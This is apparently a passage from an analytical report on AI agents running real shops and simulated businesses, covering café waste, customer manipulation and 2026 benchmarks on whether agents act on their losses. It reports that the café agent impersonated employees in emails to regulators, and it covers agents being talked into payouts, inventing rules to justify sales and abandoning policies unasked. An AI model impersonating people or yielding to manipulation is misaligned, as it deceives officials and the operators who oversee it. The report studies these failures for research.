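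A café has to waste some food to sell any. Suppose it buys 20 buns at 15 kronor each, sells 12 at 40 and throws away eight. The waste costs 120 kronor, but the café still makes 180 on the buns. If it buys none, it loses that profit and the sales of coffee that people would have bought with them.

This was one of the longest-lasting corrections in any of these businesses. Mona apparently made it unprompted, and it held for months while customers kept asking for food. They had little chance of persuading Mona to reverse it, because the telephone for reaching the agent just repeated the opening hours. The correction fixed the loss that Mona could see in its records of unsold food. Those records didn't show the larger loss, which was sales to customers who walked out. Mona needed the baristas to report that, and it isn't clear whether they did.

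### Deals with outsiders

The outsiders who got something from Mona mostly paid for it. PYMNTS reports that Mona sold 300 redeemable QR codes for $952, or about $3.17 each, and charged $317 to rename a pastry. Renaming a pastry costs a café almost nothing, and if each code bought a coffee with $1 worth of ingredients, the café would keep at least $652 from the codes. An agent that readily agrees to odd requests can make money when the people asking are willing to pay. By contrast, Ben paid nothing for his $50,000 of credit during Happy Hour at one of the office machines.

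Mona also hosted an event at a loss "for strategic exposure". The only account is one line in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*, a digest of company announcements, and it doesn't include the size of the loss or the name of the person who proposed the event. If the organiser supplied the argument about exposure, Mona may have been talked into the loss, as the newsroom agent was when it bought a PlayStation for "marketing purposes". But she may also have worked out the cost beforehand and decided that the publicity was worth it, which would make the loss an ordinary business decision.

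A deliberate choice seems somewhat more likely. A new café needs people to hear about it, unlike the fridge in Anthropic's office. If the event lost 2,000 kronor and the café makes 25 kronor on an average visit, 80 extra visits would cover the loss. The weak sales in November suggest that any benefit didn't last. Mona may also have thought of the reason afterwards.

Mona didn't give its staff everything they asked for, either. When Grzelczak wanted a proper sandwich fridge, Mona looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate. This shows the agent weighing a request against its cost. But Grzelczak had a real need and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, so the example is little evidence of how Mona would respond to a skilled liar.

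Mona caused some outsiders more trouble than they caused it. It sent suppliers emails marked "EMERGENCY", and PYMNTS reports that it impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Willison objects to experiments that burden people who never agreed to take part.

### Why there is so little manipulation

Ordinary customers probably don't often try to trick the AI. The people who tricked the office machines were colleagues who had time to build up a story on Slack over many messages. A customer in Luna's shop would have to tell such a story aloud, over the phone, with an attendant nearby. Someone who wants a bar of soap is more likely to pay $10 or leave than to try this.

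Staff also make the agents harder to reach. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet Luna's customers and restock the shelves. At the café, customers can order from an employee without speaking to Mona, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The telephone didn't work during Nextgov/FCW's visit in June, so Grzelczak relayed the reporter's questions. Baristas also have to hand over the goods, so they would probably question an order for 100 free coffees.

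If one in 200 customers tries to trick the agent, a café with ten purchases a day will see an attempt about every three weeks. Months without a report of successful manipulation are therefore weak evidence that Mona can resist it, particularly since small successes may go unreported.

Some apparent planning mistakes may also be the result of manipulation. If a wholesaler's sales pitch persuaded Luna to stock another line of candles, the result would look the same as if Luna had misjudged demand. Luna's post mentions selling local artists' work on consignment, which means the shop pays only for what it sells. This limits the loss if an artist persuades Luna to take work that doesn't sell, but most wholesalers require payment whether or not their goods sell.

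These shops show that an agent can lose most of its money without anyone trying to take it. Claudius' customers pushed it to charge too little, but an operator who prepared only for that pressure would have missed the expensive pistachios and the empty pastry case.

### What the publicity is worth

In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) writes that Andon Market has no clear purpose except as a marketing tool for Andon Labs, and admits that his own coverage helps the company. The founders describe the shop as research into how much autonomy an AI system can responsibly hold. It can be both, and either way Andon Labs gets publicity or research findings that don't appear in the shop's accounts. The company therefore has less reason than an ordinary owner to stop a loss quickly.

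The publicity probably inflated early sales as well. According to Luna's post, some customers came out of curiosity about the AI, and that won't sustain a three-year lease. Mona's decline from its first two weeks to November fits that pattern, although the lack of food must also have contributed.

Eggs that might explode are more newsworthy than a customer who lies to get $5 off a candle, which probably wouldn't be reported. Andon Labs has published far more embarrassing manipulation from its office machines, so it would probably have been willing to report a spectacular fraud at either shop. But Slashdot reported in September that the company was opening up its platform, which gives it a commercial reason to show that its agents can cope with the public. When a commenter on the forum Hacker News asked for logs that separated Luna's decisions from those of humans, Luna's reply gave a few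 examples but no logs.

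## Whether agents act on the losses they record

Luna and Mona lost money without anyone tricking them, and some of the office shops' losses may have had similar causes. When Claudius went back to offering discount codes, it may have given in to pressure from customers, or it may have failed to carry out its own new policy. Several studies from 2026 help separate these explanations, because their agents managed a business or a fund without anyone trying to deceive them.

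### A produce buyer's quarter

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes SMB Bench, a simulated produce wholesaler. For 90 days, the agent buys 18 to 20 perishable products, which the business sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with standing accounts. Each morning the agent starts a new conversation, with only its notebook and the business records carried over from the day before. It compares suppliers' quotes and places orders. It can also switch on "cover" for an account, so that the software buys any missing goods at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

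The agent's mistakes take time to show. Sales records understate demand whenever a shelf is empty. If the shop sells 9 kg of a product in eight hours and is out of stock for the other eight, demand was probably about 18 kg, and an agent that orders 9 kg for the next day will run out again. In the harder two-thirds of the tasks, accounts that receive less than they ordered also cut their later orders. If deliveries to an account fall 10% short for three weeks, the shop loses two-thirds of that account's volume. In half of those tasks, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21.

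Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models on 18 tasks, three times each, and scored 859 of the 864 runs. They compared the models with two simple programs, a fixed buying rule and a scripted expert. The buying rule estimates demand from the past 14 days, corrects for empty shelves, and orders enough from the cheapest supplier to last until a day and a half after the next delivery. It keeps no notes and never changes. The scripted expert also covers every account from the first day and combines orders to save on delivery fees. It earned $10,795 a quarter on average, more than any model.

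| Buyer | Normal quarters | Quarters with delayed effects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | $6,412 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | $907 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 | −$3,036 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$117 | −$12,942 | −$8,667 |

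Only the top three models beat the fixed rule on average, and none did so in every run. The rule seems to do better mainly because it buys enough. Each of the nine models that Bansal and colleagues examined closely bought 5% to 42% less produce than the rule, and runs with smaller purchases tended to have lower earnings. The people who wrote the rule knew that sales understate demand when stock runs out, whereas the models' instructions included no formula for correcting for this.

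Delayed effects account for most of the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly matched the rule in normal quarters, but it earned $12,741 less once customers reacted to short deliveries. The rule did not detect this change and earned $5,459 less.

### From a written diagnosis to a purchase

Many agents identified the problem in their notes and then ordered much as before. Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases in which a model wrote down a numerical forecast of demand. In 107 of them, the model stocked less than 60% of its forecast. GPT-6 Astra, the most profitable model, noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row and planned "a modest increase" in its forecast, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

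A buyer can have good reasons to order less than it expects to sell, since unsold vegetables rot. To test whether ordering less had helped, the researchers took 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written in its notes that it should restock. The models had raised their orders in only eight of them. When the researchers replayed these episodes with the orders from the notes, the value of the business at the end of the quarter was higher by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. For a shop with quarterly sales of $200,000, that is $2,600 to $5,400.

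The results for lost customers are harder to interpret. Accounts could react to short deliveries in 323 quarters. In 69 of these, the agent wrote that its own shortfalls had reduced the orders, but it then covered all six accounts within three mornings in only 12 of the 69. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters and did not act on it within three mornings in any of them.

57 agents wrote the diagnosis without acting promptly, and 254 never wrote it. Some of those 254 had little to diagnose. In the quarters where customers reacted but the supplier stayed reliable, Gemini 4 Argon had covered every account by day 14 and Astra had covered 93.5% of account products, so few of their customers would have received short deliveries. The three-morning limit is also strict, because an agent that covered only five of the six accounts, or all six a week later, counts as having failed to act. In one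 run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and did not correct course until day 71, when it switched on cover.

The best correction came from a run by Gemini 4 Argon. The agent covered two accounts on day 2 and left the other four uncovered. On day 10 it saw that those four had cut their orders by almost half while the covered two had not, and it covered the four that morning. Because it had covered only some accounts at first, it could compare the two groups, which most of the other runs could not do. On the scale used for the office shops, the agent registered the loss unprompted and corrected it.

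Scaffolding can also keep an agent from acting on what it has diagnosed, as it did with Argon. The software rejected any attempt to save more than 4,000 bytes of notes at once and returned an instruction to save them in parts. Argon often failed to do so, and in 15 of its 54 runs it went at least 40 days without saving a note. Anything it worked out on those days was lost by the next day unless it could find it again in the records.

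### Changes that might have happened anyway

An agent can change its behaviour after a loss for unrelated reasons. Bansal and colleagues could check for this because every business also had a normal version, in which short deliveries did not drive customers away. Between day 14 and day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 extended its cover by 13 percentage points in the quarters where customers reacted and by 26 points in the normal quarters, so the first increase is not good evidence that it learned from losing customers.

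Agents made major changes to their cover somewhat more often when customers reacted, in 20% of quarters compared with 11%. But none of the nine models showed a reliably larger increase in cover after day 14 than in its own normal quarters. The office shops had no such control, so even a well-timed improvement there may not have been a response to a loss.

### Too little action and too much

Agents in a similar simulation were much better at naming problems but still handled them badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) put four models in charge of an electronics importer's orders for 26 weeks and required a written explanation with each order. The models identified 84% to 88% of hidden problems, such as a congested port, usually within a week, but two of the four did worse than a rule that ignored every warning sign.

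These agents' instructions described the possible problems, and the agents had caused none of them. The produce buyers had to work out that they had driven their customers away, which may be why so few of them wrote it down.

Acting more would not always have helped. The two models that did worse than the rule ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had recognised a problem, but they seem to have spent too much on preventing shortages. Air freight costs $15 a unit, sea freight costs $4, and each missed sale costs $20. If an agent flies in 20 units when five would have been enough, it pays $220 more than it would by sea and avoids only $100 in missed sales.

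Gathering more information doesn't ensure that agents act on their losses either. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 looked up all the important evidence before 97% of its orders and price changes in a simulated supermarket. It was one of two models out of seven that stayed in business for 180 days, but its final net worth was about 24,400, less than its initial budget of 30,000. Agents tended to choose cheap suppliers and neglect the returns that poor quality caused. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a year-long simulation of online selling, agents sometimes reinforced a wrong assumption by saving it in memory.

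### Training an agent to keep to a policy

Bansal and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, to act more consistently. They took archived quarters run by stronger models, restored the simulation to a morning between day 60 and day 85, and had Qwen finish each quarter four times. An attempt earned a reward only if it ended with more profit than the archived run. Training then made the choices in the successful attempts more likely. In an earlier experiment, a related model had learned to copy the stronger models' actions directly. It broke off with errors in 17 of 24 tests and never beat the original run.

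The researchers then compared the trained and untrained versions over 12 quarters each, in a business that neither had seen.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the effect of empty shelves in its reasoning | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Times it switched cover off again, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Average result per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

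Training changed what the agent did far more than what it recognised, which supports treating diagnosis and action as separate abilities. The financial improvement of $1,489 is less certain. Its standard error is $1,133, so it could be due to chance, and the trained agent still lost money.

Both versions also had instructions to cover every account from the first day, a policy the researchers had worked out from the records of other businesses. Training therefore made the agent better at following its operator's policy, but this doesn't show that the agent could learn a policy from its own losses.

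In its worst quarter, the untrained version abandoned a good policy without anyone asking it to. It misread what had happened after a single onion order, concluded that its earlier analysis was backwards, and over two days issued 31 instructions to switch cover off. Customers received 441 kg less than they had ordered, and the business lost $13,913 that quarter.

Keeping to the policy cost the trained agent money because it protected its customers but kept ordering too little stock. It spent $11,868 a quarter at the expensive local market, compared with $4,190 for Astra. About 90% of its spending there came when it could have bought the goods wholesale on credit.

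### A shop that did better without a manager

*KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 days at a small general store in Delhi. One model plays the manager, cashier, helper and bookkeeper as four separate agents. The manager can read the accounts but learns what the staff did only from their messages. Some customers pressure the shop by bargaining or asking for credit, but a program decides what they will pay and another model only writes their words.

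The researchers tested four open-weight models three times each and ran two scripted shops for comparison.

| Who managed the shop | Average result | How the month went |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted shopkeeper | Rs 103,434 | Restocked daily to a fixed plan |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Rs 13,683 | Made a profit in all three runs |
| Gemma 4 31B | −Rs 3,730 | Ranged from a profit of Rs 37,226 to a loss of Rs 40,762 |
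| Nobody | −Rs 114,995 | Staff sold the existing stock and ordered nothing |
| LFM2.5-8B | −Rs 126,554 | Manager mostly gave up |
| gpt-oss-20b | −Rs 193,411 | Kept ordering goods it couldn't sell |

The scripted shopkeeper has an unfair advantage because it sees the stock directly and always writes to suppliers in the right language, so a shop with no manager is a better comparison. Rent, wages and other running costs come to Rs 4,157 a day, or about Rs 125,000 over the month, so a manager who did nothing would have lost less than LFM2.5 or gpt-oss did.

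Churiwal and colleagues don't report whether any model recognised its losses and reduced them within the month. LFM2.5 did limit its losses, but by giving up. On the first day of one run, it wrote to a supplier it had invented, received a list of the real ones, and noted a possible problem with message delivery. On day 4 and most later days, its only action was to go home at opening time. This avoided paying for more goods, and it lost about Rs 67,000 less than gpt-oss. But it had blamed the message system, and it kept losing money to running costs, much like the agent in Vending-Bench that declared its business closed.

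The failures of gpt-oss are hard to blame on delayed feedback. The model sent suppliers nearly 15,000 emails over its three runs, and they replied to reject 46% as unreadable. Weak Hindi would explain many of the rejections, but suppliers who read English also rejected 23% of its emails. The model sent thousands more messages to suppliers that didn't exist, although every error message listed the ones that did.

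In one of Gemma's runs, the helper wrote that it was taking the whole delivery, then entered zero for every item in the same step, and the shop had no milk that day. The form asked how many packs to keep, and Gemma misread it eight times. Simple errors like this may explain some of the gap between diagnosis and action in other studies.

### Trading agents and the people who rewrote their prompts

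In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe a market that their company, DX Research Group, ran for agents trading with real money. Over 21 days, 3,505 agents traded about $20 million worth of 12 memecoins, using more than 5,000 ether from their users. Every agent used the same Qwen model. Users adjusted sliders for settings such as how actively to trade, and could write a strategy, but only the agents chose trades. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so buying and selling a token cost about 4.5% even if the price didn't move.

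Before the launch, the company tested the agents for about three weeks and revised the prompt 24 times.

| Failure in the tests | What the operators changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents justified sales with rules nobody had written | Removed legal-sounding wording and told agents that past decisions set no precedent | Invented rules fell from 57% to 3% of decisions to sell |
| Agents fixated on fees and didn't trade | Put the fee next to typical daily price movements | Fees drove fewer than 10% of decisions to wait, down from 32.5% |
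| Agents read rough numbers as targets | Replaced the numbers with comparisons | The most active setting no longer traded less than the middle one |
| Agents sold a token whose holders were due compensation | Explained the compensation before showing the fall in price | The share of money invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% |

Small changes to the prompt could have large effects. In one version, the sentence about the 2.3% fee was in the eighth paragraph, and agents mentioned fees in 3% of their reasoning. When the operators moved it to the first paragraph, the figure rose to 74%. In another version, the prompt suggested how often an agent should hold back at each activity level. Agents at the highest level then traded on 8.3% of their turns, compared with 10.7% at the middle level.

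In all these cases, people found the fault and fixed it. They replayed 3,000 situations with different prompts and had another model classify the agents' reasoning. Some of the agents' records had made matters worse, because agents treated their past decisions as rules or as a rhythm to keep up. The operators then filtered the history that agents could see.

It's less clear that every change helped the users. In tests before the launch, the operators counted more investment as an improvement. An agent that gives too much weight to fees misses opportunities, but it also avoids bad trades in risky tokens. During the live run, the most successful group of active users that Barton and colleagues report was 87 people who used the sliders and written strategies but never the chat, and only 41% of them finished with a profit. The company's 99.9% success rate is the share of valid trades that went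 through, whether or not they made money.

The company didn't change the model, prompt template or software during the 21 days, so any correction had to come from an agent or from its user, who could change the agent's settings or pause it. Barton and colleagues don't report how often agents changed their behaviour after losing money, so the study documents the operators' corrections much better than the agents' own.

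### What carries over to persuasive customers

Qwen dropped its cover policy without anyone asking, so persuasion isn't needed to explain why Claudius brought back its discount codes. Claudius might have failed to follow its new policy after announcing it even if customers had said nothing. The written forecasts also support this explanation, because agents ignored their own notes in most of those cases when there was nobody to please by doing so.

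The rates don't transfer to a shop with haggling customers. The loss from a below-cost sale is easier to notice, because anyone can see it by comparing the price with the invoice, whereas the produce buyers had to infer sales that never happened. Correcting the loss is probably harder, because a customer who loses a discount can complain, while nobody is disappointed when a buyer orders more produce. None of these studies tested a correction against someone who kept pushing to undo it, so none could show a lasting correction in the sense used for the office shops.

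If SMB Bench's customers could talk, its replay method could show how often an agent drops a policy because customers persuade it to and how often it fails to follow through on its own. Researchers could restore the same morning in two versions, with the same notes and new policy, and have customers argue against the policy in only one. If the agent abandoned the policy in 30% of runs without the arguments and 80% of runs with them, persuasion would account for the difference of 50 percentage points, and the other 30 would be the agent's own failure to follow through.

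Training an agent to follow its policy consistently might protect it from a customer who only pleads, but it might not help against someone who impersonates the operator, as in the newsroom. A consistent agent could follow a forged policy as faithfully as a real one.

Limits outside the model are more dependable. DX's agents could swap tokens but couldn't withdraw money, so no argument could have produced a payout like Freysa's. They could still make bad trades. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. The agents had no contact with one another, but all saw the same market data, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. Someone with enough money to move the price might be able to start such a rush without messaging any agent.
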